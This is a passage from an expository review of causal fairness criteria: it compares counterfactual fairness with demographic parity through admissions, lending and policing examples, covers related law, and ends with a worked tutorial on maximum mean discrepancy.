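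Other facts about the applicants can narrow this range, an approach that *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) develops. Suppose that group membership does not affect a person's region, and that half the applicants come from one region, where the school makes offers to 60 percent of each group. It makes no offers elsewhere. Within that region, at least 20 percent of people would get an offer whichever group they belonged to, because 60 + 60 exceeds 100 by 20. They make up at least 10 percent of all applicants, and applicants from elsewhere would be rejected in either group, so group membership can change at most 40 percent of decisions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses bounds instead of exact fairness measures, because even the true causal diagram usually leaves the counterfactual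 probabilities undetermined.

Some statisticians conclude that such questions do not belong in science. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, attribute this view to Philip Dawid, who published a critique of counterfactuals in 2000. They reply that counterfactuals still help define concepts such as fairness and harm. Silva shares some of Dawid's distaste for unnecessary counterfactuals, but notes that even Dawid accepts some uses of them. Anyone who rejects all untestable claims must give up counterfactual fairness as a requirement, because parity cannot replace it.

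### Assumptions that restore the link

Suppose the school is willing to assume that one error term serves for both groups, as in X = 70 − 10A + U. It looks for a linear predictor,

Ŷ = λ₁A + λ₂X + λ₃

and wants it to satisfy parity. Substituting the equation for X gives

Ŷ = (λ₁ − 10λ₂)A + λ₂U + constant

The average predictions of the groups differ by λ₁ − 10λ₂, so parity requires λ₁ = 10λ₂. The predictor is then λ₂U plus a constant, which is counterfactually fair. Silva works through a similar example in which parity leads an analyst to X − A, which equals the error term. Reaching counterfactual fairness this way depends heavily on the equation for X as well as on parity. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, and considers this far less interesting than the claimed equivalence.

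The form of the predictor also matters. The reversed-rank predictor satisfies parity in this same causal model without being counterfactually fair, which is possible because it is not linear in A and X.

A weaker assumption is that every person would have the same rank in either group, even if the gap in points varies. For example, someone at the 90th percentile of group 0 would have been at the 90th percentile of group 1. If X is a single continuous feature, parity then guarantees counterfactual fairness for any predictor that uses only X and A and whose output never falls as X rises within a group.

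Let h_a(r) be the prediction for someone at rank r in group a. Since h_a never falls as r rises, the person at rank 0.9 by test score is also at rank 0.9 by prediction, apart from ties. So h_a is the quantile function of the group's predictions. Under parity, both groups have the same distribution of predictions and therefore the same quantile function. This means h₀(r) = h₁(r), so a person who would have the same rank in either group gets the same prediction in both.

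The standardised score meets these conditions, and so does quantile mapping when the preliminary score rises with X, but reversed ranks fail them because the prediction falls as X rises in group 1.

Whether ranks would stay the same depends on what separates the groups. De Lara and Ganassali describe two equally strong universities that grade on different scales. If only the grading differs, a student in the top 5 percent at one would plausibly be in the top 5 percent at the other. The assumption that ranks stay the same is harder to defend if the disadvantage falls unevenly, for example because only some members of group 1 attended bad schools. If those members had been in group 0, they would have overtaken their classmates.

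### Matching people on several features

Real files contain several features, so "the same rank" no longer has a single meaning. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, propose matching whole sets of features, as *FlipTest* does. They allow any mapping that turns one group's distribution into the other's, but favour optimal transport, the mapping with the smallest average squared change. With one feature, this mapping preserves ranks.

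In an example with body measurements from 260 women and 247 men, the mapping's counterfactual for a man of 190 cm and 80 kg was a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. On the law school data, De Lara and colleagues compared optimal transport with an additive causal model, which shifts every student's test score and grade average by fixed amounts. The two methods behaved similarly, though the causal model produced some grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. De Lara and colleagues also prove that optimal transport gives the same counterfactuals as certain causal models, including the common linear additive ones.

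Even when optimal transport defines the counterfactuals, a sensible-looking predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose applicants' mathematics and verbal scores are independent and have the same standard normal distribution in both groups. The school uses the mathematics score as its prediction of success in group 0 and the verbal score in group 1. Parity holds, and a higher score never lowers anyone's prediction. The groups' score distributions already match, so optimal transport leaves every person's scores unchanged. An applicant with a mathematics score of 2 and a verbal score of −1 therefore gets a prediction of 2 in group 0 and −1 in group 1.

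A predictor that is fair under a given mapping must give the same prediction to both people in each pair that the mapping matches. Parity then follows, because the mapping turns one group's distribution into the other's. Parity requires only that some matching, not necessarily the given mapping, pairs equal predictions across the groups.

The choice of mapping is also disputable. If both groups have the same distribution of independent scores, swapping everyone's mathematics and verbal scores is another valid mapping, which gives the same applicant a counterpart with scores of −1 and 2. De Lara and colleagues also allow a random match between the groups, which corresponds to ρ = 0, but they reject it as intuitively unjustifiable and concede that intuition and feasibility guide the choice.

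De Lara and Ganassali compare three ways of extending rank preservation to several features. The first is optimal transport. The second matches ranks on one feature, then matches ranks on another among people with the same value of the first, so the order of the features matters. The third defines ranks for whole sets of features at once. These methods all agree when there is a single feature but generally differ when there are several, and De Lara and Ganassali argue that optimal transport is not always the natural choice. They work out which causal models justify each method, so an analyst still has to make causal assumptions to choose one.

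### When only a lottery is fair

If group membership affects people's features unpredictably, there may be no useful counterfactually fair predictor. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues prove this for decision rules based on a finite set of possible files. Let Z be the part of the file that group membership does not affect. Suppose that any person, had they belonged to another group, could with positive probability have had any file from that group with the same Z. By Theorem 2, a counterfactually fair rule must then give everyone with the same Z the same chance of an offer.

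The proof is short when the file contains only group membership and a test score, so that Z is empty. Suppose the applicant with the highest chance of an offer belongs to group 0. Counterfactual fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in group 1. Every score in group 1 has a positive weight in this average, and no chance is higher than this applicant's, so everyone in group 1 must have the same chance as the applicant. The chance of any other member of group 0 must also equal an average over group 1, so the school must give all applicants the same chance, as in a lottery.

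Adding age to the file would not help much. If age is unrelated to race, a fair rule could use age but not the test score, so the school would be choosing students by age.

Silva's example leads to the same conclusion when ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1. A predictor based on both of a person's potential scores, such as their average, would be fair, but the file contains only one of the two scores. The school could estimate the other, but the estimate would depend on which score the school saw.

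The theorem does not apply if group membership changes every score by the same amount. For example, if being in group 1 lowers every score by 10 points, requiring 75 points in group 0 and 65 in group 1 is counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be exceptions, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways that vary between people. This seems right for race, and it means that the additive models in much of the literature make counterfactual fairness look easier to achieve than it is.

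### Six algorithms on the law school data

Rosenblatt and Witter also present an experiment comparing six ways of predicting law students' first-year grades. Three are versions of Kusner and colleagues' levels, with unawareness used in place of Level 1. Two are the benchmarks, quantile mapping and its simpler bell-curve version (rescaling). The sixth is the full linear model, which uses every feature.

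To test for parity, Rosenblatt and Witter divide the students into four groups by race and gender and calculate the Kruskal-Wallis statistic. It ranks all N predictions together and compares the groups' average ranks:

H = (N − 1) × Σ_i n_i(r̄_i − r̄)² / Σ_i Σ_j (r_ij − r̄)²

Here n_i is the size of group i, r_ij is the rank of its member j, r̄_i is the group's average rank, and r̄ is the average rank overall. If four groups have the same distribution, H averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 in about 5 percent of samples.

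| Method | H | p-value | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness ("Level 1") | 221 | 9.81 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.346 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 69.3 | 5.97 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Rescaling | 0.165 | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.035 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Full linear model | 829 | 2.53 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |

Level 2 and the benchmarks show no sign of a difference between the groups, while the other methods clearly violate parity. The benchmarks are also slightly more accurate than Level 2. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple methods outperform the causal ones in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. They report similar findings on loan data and synthetic healthcare data.

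Even a tiny H does not prove parity. The test compares average ranks, so it can miss a difference in spread between groups with the same average rank, as Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge. The p-value is the probability of an H at least as large as the one observed if the groups do not differ. Rosenblatt and Witter incorrectly describe it as the probability that the groups share a median.

The experiment does not test whether the benchmarks are counterfactually fair. Levels 2 and 3 meet this criterion automatically because they use only their own estimates of the latent variables. For the benchmarks, the paper relies on Theorem 4. A more informative test would have used a causal model to simulate each student's data as a member of the other groups, applied quantile mapping to the simulated data, and checked whether the prediction changed.

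Silva objects that the experiment confuses the definition of counterfactual fairness with its application to a causal model that may be wrong. For example, the Level 3 residuals should be independent of race and gender, but the test-score residual has an H of 84.6. Regressing the score on race and gender equalises the average residual between races and between genders, but not the spread or shape of the distributions. The failure of parity is therefore evidence against the additive model, and does not show how a fair predictor would behave under a correct one.

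### Does a fair predictor have to keep people in order?

Rosenblatt and Witter also drew 40 Black men at random from the law school data and ranked them by each method's predictions. The order was the same under the full model and the two benchmarks, but differed greatly between unawareness, Level 2 and Level 3. They were surprised, and asked how methods that were fair by the same definitions could make such different predictions about individuals. They propose that a fair algorithm should preserve group ordering, meaning that people within each group should stay in the order that the unfair labels gave them.

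According to their Proposition 9, this goal can conflict with counterfactual fairness. In the proof, a coin toss decides which one of two people, Teal and Lucas, is charming. The predictor forecasts success for short people with charm and tall people without it.

This is the reversed-rank predictor in yes-or-no form. Changing a person's height always changes their prediction, yet the predictor meets the definition of counterfactual fairness. The file contains no information about charm, so each person has an even chance of a favourable prediction at either height. The predictor would fail the stricter version, which requires equal predictions. The proposition therefore depends on a loophole in the definition and has little bearing on predictors that use informative files. Silva adds that the example links one person's charm to another's, whereas counterfactual fairness considers each person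 separately.

Silva was not surprised that the order changed on the law school data. Quantile mapping keeps the order within each group, so the benchmarks were certain to agree with the full model. The causal methods should be expected to produce different orders, because they filter the information in the file in different ways and the features predict first-year grades only weakly.

In an appendix, Silva repeats the comparison without any causal method. One set of scores is the students' true first-year averages, which no school would know at admission, and the other is predictions from a full linear regression. Silva applies quantile mapping to both and compares the resulting orders for several samples of 40 Black students. The two orders are only weakly related, although both come from the procedure that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend. Silva therefore doubts that preserving the order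 of any particular unfair predictor has much value.

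## Cases in which the criteria demand different predictions

Demographic parity rules out any difference between the groups' results, regardless of its cause, while counterfactual fairness rules out any effect of group membership on a person's prediction, even if the groups' results are the same.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue against parity in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, female applicants to a university faced barriers at school that lowered their entrance exam scores. Parity would equalise the admission rates of men and women without considering qualifications. This could be unfair if one group is better qualified. Parity also constrains only each group's admission rate, so the university could satisfy it by giving the women's places to those who faced the fewest barriers.

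The objection about qualifications also applies to counterfactual fairness, because a counterfactually fair predictor must remove any difference in qualifications that group membership caused. Only the objection about who gets the places distinguishes the two criteria.

### Red cars

In the red car example, race (A) affects the preference for red cars but not the number of accidents. Let X = A + U measure the preference, where U is aggressive driving with a variance of 1, and let the accident rate equal U. If the groups are the same size, a least-squares regression on X alone predicts 0.8X plus a constant. Its predictions are 0.8 higher on average for group 1, although both groups have the same average accident rate. These predictions violate both criteria, while predicting X − A, which equals U, satisfies both.

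The criteria disagree if the insurer's customers are not typical of the population. Suppose its advertising attracts more aggressive drivers from group 1, so that U averages 0.5 among customers in group 1 and 0 among those in group 0. Predicting Ŷ = U is still counterfactually fair, because no driver's prediction would change with their race, but it violates parity because the groups' average predictions differ. To restore parity, the insurer could predict U − 0.5A, but then a driver from group 1 would pay less than an equally aggressive driver from group 0, which violates counterfactual fairness.

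### Arrest records

Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrest records to predict crime, where segregated housing makes residents' neighbourhoods depend on race. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 10 percent of the residents commit an offence. Police arrest 40 percent of offenders in the first neighbourhood, which is more heavily policed, and 20 percent in the second, so the arrest rates are 4 and 2 percent. If 75 percent of group 1 and 25 percent of group 0 live in the first neighbourhood, and the rest live in the second, the groups' arrest rates are 3.5 and 2.5 percent, although they offend at the same rate.

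A predictor that uses the neighbourhood's arrest rate as each resident's predicted risk violates demographic parity. It also violates counterfactual fairness if some residents would have lived in the other neighbourhood had they belonged to the other group. Predicting a 10 percent risk for everyone satisfies both criteria.

Adding race to the regression does not solve the problem here, as it did for the red cars. In the linear version, neighbourhood is X = αA + βU and arrests are Y = γU + θX. X and A together determine U, so a regression on both reproduces the arrests exactly:

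Ŷ = (γ + βθ)U + αθA

Changing a person's race changes the prediction by αθ, the effect of race on arrests through neighbourhood. Kusner and colleagues propose modelling the differences in enforcement and basing predictions on U instead.

This is Anthis and Veitch's measurement-error case. The two criteria are equivalent under their assumptions, so the city could just check parity. If an analyst wrongly believed that race did not affect where people lived, the predictions of 4 and 2 percent would pass the analyst's check for counterfactual fairness but still violate parity.

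Neither criterion makes arrests an accurate measure of crime. Suppose police also heavily patrol the streets around a stadium, and people are equally likely to live there whatever their race. A predictor could then satisfy either criterion while assigning those residents a high risk of crime.

### A gap in qualifications

In the university example, women's scores are lower because of earlier disadvantage. Suppose talent is spread evenly from 40 to 100 among both men and women, and each man's score equals his talent. Half of the women faced no disadvantage, and their scores also equal their talent. The other half score 20 points below their talent. The university admits men who score above 80, which is a third of them.

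The university can satisfy parity by admitting women who score above 70, who also make up a third of their group. Counterfactual fairness requires it to admit the women who would have scored above 80 as men. If the files show who faced barriers, it can do this by setting the threshold at 80 for women who faced none and 60 for the others.

| Applicants | Talent needed, one threshold for women | Share admitted | Talent needed, counterfactual fairness | Share admitted |
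|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 33% | 80 | 33% |
| Women without barriers | 70 | 50% | 80 | 33% |
| Women with barriers | 90 | 17% | 80 | 33% |

With one threshold for all women, the university admits a woman with a talent of 75 who faced no barriers and rejects a woman with a talent of 85 who faced barriers. This happens even though the university admits the highest scorers in each group. Some of the extra credit meant for women who faced barriers goes to women who did not.

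If the university does not know who faced barriers, counterfactual fairness gives it no useful rule, because an applicant who scored 100 would need to have the same chance of admission as one who scored 80, 60 or 40.

Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by assuming that a person would have the same rank in any group. In the example, it would match a woman's score of 70 with a man's score of 80, because a third of each group scores higher. A university that used the method could still end up with a single threshold for women and favour those who faced few barriers, which are Zhang and colleagues' objections to parity. They acknowledge that the assumption about rank might not hold in some settings.

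The method was developed for a programme that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm chose whether a patient got a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relied on reported pain might give them too few calls from counsellors. If ethnicity lowers all their reports without changing how they rank against one another, matching ranks corrects the bias. If only some of them under-report, the correction will be too large for some and too small for others.

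A university might also accept part of the gap. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, an admissions committee uses path-specific fairness to accept the effect of race on college preparation but reject its effect on test scores through access to coaching or cultural bias in the test.

### An applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness can give too little credit to law school applicants whose disability halves their study time. Suppose that without the disability, both groups' scores would be spread evenly between 40 and 100. The disability lowers a person's score by 20 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants without the disability then score from 60 to 100, and applicants with it score from 60 to 80. The school makes offers to the quarter of applicants without the disability who score at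 least 90.

| Rule | Score needed with the disability | Share of these applicants who get an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 90 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 75 | 25% |
| Counterfactual fairness, true causal model | 70 | 50% |

Demographic parity adjusts too little for the disability because the applicants who have it are a more highly selected group. All of them would have scored at least 80 without the disability, so equal offer rates hold them to a higher standard than other applicants.

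Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor, such as the average of a person's two potential scores, still ranks an applicant with the disability above one without it who has the same score. This determines which applicant ranks higher, but not how much to adjust for the disability. A standard rank-preserving model, fitted only to the people who applied, would match a score of 75 with the disability to a score of 90 without it and reproduce the parity rule. It would also match 70 to 80, which restores only 10 of the 20 lost points.

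### Risks that remain after a fair prediction

The applicant will still have the disability in law school. Silva considers this a better objection to counterfactual fairness than the one about causal assumptions. If a student still has a lower chance of graduating, an offer may not help them, and a less demanding course might serve them better. Lending raises the same problem. Suppose two groups of business owners have the same fair scores, but 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second would repay, because customers avoid businesses owned by the second group. If the bank makes 100 loans of $10,000 to each group and gets nothing back from defaulters, it loses $100,000 more on the second group, and ten more owners in that group are left with a failed business and a debt.

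This objection supports predicting the actual risk, including the part that prejudice causes. It does not support demographic parity, because equal approval rates would have the same effect.

Silva answers that a higher chance of failure does not make failure certain, and that institutions could carry more of the burden. Governments or charities could cover some of the losses on loans, and universities could let struggling students transfer easily to a more suitable course. Silva also separates predictions from decisions. A bank could use the actual risk to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by their fair scores. This seems sensible, but the combined procedure is no longer counterfactually fair, because some applicants would pass the screening only if they belonged to the other group.

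Kusner and colleagues concede that fair lending cannot stop customers from discriminating, and that it may sound unfair to make banks lose money because of other people's prejudice. They hope that more loans would produce more successful businesses owned by women, which might reduce the prejudice. They do not estimate this effect, which would have to outweigh the harm to owners who default.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

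Nilforoshan and colleagues argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal fairness can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. They consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Stakeholders value graduation and diversity, and the value of admitting an applicant with file x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | X = x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to group 1, otherwise 0)

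Here λ ≥ 0 is the weight a stakeholder puts on admitting members of group 1. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same budget is better for every stakeholder, whatever their λ.

Their Theorem 1 states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The main conditions are:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on the order of applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
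- Every group can include applicants worth admitting.
- The values an applicant would have in the different groups have a joint density. Roughly, knowing an applicant's value in one group must not determine their value in another.

"Almost every" is a technical term meaning that exceptions exist but are negligible, in the way that a line takes up no area in a square. The theorem also covers path-specific versions that compare average decisions within a finite number of categories.

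A counterfactually fair policy can be worse for everyone. For example, a college has 800 applicants from group 0 and 200 from group 1, and can admit 500. In each group, half the applicants have high test scores and a 90 percent chance of graduating, and half have low scores and a 50 percent chance. If group membership could have changed anyone's score unpredictably, only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

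| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 | 350 |
| All applicants with high scores | 100 | 450 |
| 380 high scorers from group 0; 100 high and 20 low scorers from group 1 | 120 | 442 |

The last policy produces more graduates and more students from group 1 than the lottery, so every stakeholder of the assumed kind prefers it. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 applicants, where one group had fewer educational opportunities and lower average scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was again a lottery, and other policies achieved more diversity and more graduates.

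Parity does much better in the small example. A policy that admits everyone with a high score admits half of each group, so it satisfies parity, and no policy produces more graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that every undominated policy uses a threshold for each group, and parity often permits such policies.

The theorem does not apply to the additive admission test model, in which a person's score in one group determines their score in the other. How much the theorem matters therefore depends on how often group membership affects people unpredictably.

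"Every stakeholder" means everyone whose preferences concern only which students the college admits. This excludes someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect a person's chances even if more students graduate as a result. A policy counts as dominated no matter how small the possible improvement is. The lottery leaves room for a large improvement, but the theorem does not imply that every fair policy does.

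Anthis and Veitch point out that accuracy on biased data may be the wrong measure of what is lost by requiring fairness. They prove that, under some kinds of selection, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor overall in a population without the selection. But they assume that group membership and the outcome are associated only because of the selection. In the admissions simulation, race affects students' actual preparation, so their result does not show that the loss of accuracy would disappear without the selection.

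Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected results and including any preference for diversity in the objective. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reach the same negative result about fairness constraints in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same college example and proposes another measure, based on how decisions affect people's lives, which many undominated policies can satisfy. Such approaches still need causal estimates, such as the probability that a rejected applicant would have graduated.

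### Race and sex as causes

Counterfactual fairness assumes that it makes sense to set a person's race or sex to another value. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that it often does not, and that the answer depends on what race is. They consider three views:

- **Essentialism** defines races by inherited biological features. One can imagine changing such a feature, but scientists and philosophers have extensively challenged the view.
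- **Scepticism** denies that races exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- **Constructivism** holds that history and social power created racial categories. Race then consists partly of a person's position in a social hierarchy, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it separately from that hierarchy.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may commit its users to the essentialist view. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' reply that experiments can change the perception of race, because people who disagree about what race is also disagree about what it means to perceive it.

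As part of this criticism, Kasirzadeh and Smart write that counterfactual fairness keeps a person's other features the same, but this describes the flip test. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) uses constructivism to support the approach of counterfactual fairness, on the grounds that if race is a social construct that influences other features, those features should change when race does.

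*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that race must be modular in a causal model, meaning that one can intervene on race alone and trace the effects. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to belong to a race, then neighbourhood is not an effect of race, and drawing an arrow from one to the other is a mistake. One response, which the paper attributes to Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, is to treat race as a bundle of components and study the effect of each. Another is to study signals of race, but *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports the objection that perceived race does not capture all the dimensions of race. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) notes that on nearly all accounts of race, the categories depend on classifying people by descent, although constructivists think there is more to race than this classification.

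An employer can reject someone because of their name even if no experiment could change everything that makes up race. Silva is therefore right to reject the argument that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause because race has many components and no single intervention obviously controls them all. Silva calls this version of the objection a zombie. But counterfactual fairness requires the school to compute what an applicant would have scored, so the school has to decide which components of race change, not just establish that some of them have an effect.

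Anthis and Veitch illustrate the choice of counterfactual with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court assesses for his risk of reoffending. Imagining Bob as White requires deciding whether his parents were White too and whether he grew up in the same neighbourhood. Suppose an applicant from group 1 scored 66. The score would have been 68 if the applicant's parents had been from group 0 but the neighbourhood and school had stayed the same, and 76 if the family had also lived where most of group 0 lives. A fair predictor could add 2 points under the first counterfactual or 10 under the second, and no test result can show which is right.

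Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and why a counterfactual person who differs only in race is a suitable comparison. The answers would at least show which of the two corrections the school had chosen, though they would not settle the philosophical dispute. Demographic parity doesn't require this choice because it only compares groups as recorded, but someone still has to decide how to record them.

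### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

United States law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. Counterfactual fairness resembles the ban on disparate treatment. Anthis and Veitch cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court used a "but-for" test of causation, and *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which it held that a statistical disparity was not enough to prove discrimination. But an employer who relies on qualifications does not usually commit disparate treatment just because discrimination at school affected those qualifications, whereas counterfactual fairness treats that effect as unfair. Parity is closer to the ban on disparate impact, except that an employer can defend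 a disparity by showing that the rule is necessary for the job. Federal agencies have recently retreated from disparate impact. A 2025 executive order told them to stop using it "to the maximum degree possible", and the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. A rule removing disparate impact from federal regulation of equal credit took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The housing department has proposed to rescind its own rule and leave the question to the courts, according to Spencer Fane's *HUD moves to dismantle its disparate impact framework*. States can still be stricter, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending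 pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation" because of racial or ethnic origin. The words "would be" allow the other person to be hypothetical, but that person must generally have the same relevant qualifications for the situation to be comparable. A flip test also keeps these qualifications the same. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A parity gap can therefore help to show indirect discrimination but does not prove it.

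## How maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions, such as the distributions of scores in two groups. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses it to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. In one of the paper's examples, two laboratories measure the same type of tissue and want to know whether they can safely combine their data.

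### Functions with different averages

Two distributions P and Q are the same if and only if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. To show that they differ, it is enough to find one function whose averages differ. If P and Q have different means, f(x) = x will do. If they have the same mean but different spreads, f(x) = x² will do. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

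MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [E f(x) − E f(y)]

Here E denotes an average, x is a draw from P and y is a draw from Q. (In this section, x and y are two values to compare, not features and an outcome.)

The class F can't contain every continuous function with values between −1 and 1. If two samples have no value in common, some such function equals 1 at every point of one sample and −1 at every point of the other. Its averages over the two samples then differ by 2, even if both samples came from the same distribution. F has to exclude functions that change so abruptly but still contain enough functions to detect any real difference between the distributions.

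The Wasserstein-1 distance also has this form, with F as the set of functions whose slope is never steeper than 1. For scores, the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold has this form too, with F as the set of functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1. MMD usually refers to the version in which a kernel defines F.

### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel k(x, y) gives the similarity of two values. The Gaussian kernel is

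k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2σ²))

The similarity equals 1 when x and y are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 0.2, two scores that are 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.607, and two that are 0.6 apart have a similarity of 0.011.

Every kernel is an inner product of feature vectors:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

The feature map φ turns a value into a list of numbers, and the inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. For example, the feature map φ(x) = (x, x²) gives the kernel xy + x²y². The feature vector of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many entries, one for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

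φ_n(x) = exp(−x² / (2σ²)) × (x/σ)ⁿ / √(n!)

Nobody has to calculate these entries, because the kernel gives the inner product directly.

The mean embedding of P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E φ(x). If φ(x) = (x, x²), the mean embedding consists of the averages of x and x².

F can now be defined as the set of functions f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ whose weight vector f has a length of at most 1. Each function is a weighted sum of the features, and the limit on length excludes the abrupt functions. Without that limit, the functions form what mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The formula for MMD follows in four steps:

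1. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so E f(x) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩. The difference to maximise is therefore ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.
2. This inner product is largest when f has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. Its value is then the length of μ_P − μ_Q, so MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.
3. Squaring gives MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.
4. An inner product of two averages is the average inner product of independent draws. If x and x′ are independent draws from P, then ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ = E⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = E k(x, x′). The same reasoning applies to the other two inner products.

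The result is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

MMD² is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is 0.

The function with the largest difference in averages is called the witness function. At a point t, it is proportional to E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), so it is positive where t is more similar to draws from P and negative where t is more similar to draws from Q.

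### Two estimates from four scores

Suppose a sample from P contains the scores 0.2 and 0.4, and a sample from Q contains 0.6 and 0.8. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2, scores 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.607, scores 0.4 apart have 0.135, and scores 0.6 apart have 0.011.

The biased estimate replaces each average in the formula with an average over all pairs in the samples. For samples of sizes m and n, it is

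(1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The double sums within each sample include the similarity of each score to itself, which is always 1. The unbiased estimate leaves out these terms and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n².

| | Biased | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within {0.2, 0.4} | (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803 | 0.607 |
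| Average similarity within {0.6, 0.8} | 0.803 | 0.607 |
| Average similarity between the samples | (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Estimate of MMD² (from unrounded figures) | **1.162** | **0.769** |

The witness function gives the same result as the biased estimate. Its unscaled values at the four scores are 0.730, 0.432, −0.432 and −0.730. They average 0.581 in the first sample and −0.581 in the second, a difference of 1.162. Scaling the function to length 1 changes this difference to √1.162 = 1.078, which is the MMD itself.

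The biased estimate is too high on average because comparing scores with themselves exaggerates the similarity within each sample. For a Gaussian kernel, the average excess is

(1 − E k(x, x′))/m + (1 − E k(y, y′))/n

If both samples come from a standard normal distribution and the bandwidth is 1, the biased estimate of squared MMD averages 0.017 for two samples of 50, although the true value is 0. For one sample of 20 and another of 10,000, it averages 0.021, nearly all of it due to the small sample. Because the bias depends on sample size, biased estimates from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

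The unbiased estimate is correct on average but can be negative. For the samples {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.8}, it is −0.645, while the biased estimate is 0.220. *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) points out that one therefore can't take the square root of the unbiased estimate to estimate MMD, whereas the biased estimate is never negative.

### Which differences a kernel can detect

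The linear kernel k(x, y) = xy compares only means. Its feature map is φ(x) = x, so the mean embedding of a distribution is its mean, and

MMD² = (E x − E y)²

The normal distributions N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0. The kernel with φ(x) = (x, x²) gives a positive MMD for this pair, but it gives 0 for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if their shapes differ.

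A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is 0 if and only if the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y|/λ), where λ is the bandwidth.

We can calculate MMD² for N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, and if it has mean 0 and variance v, the average similarity is 1/√(1 + v).

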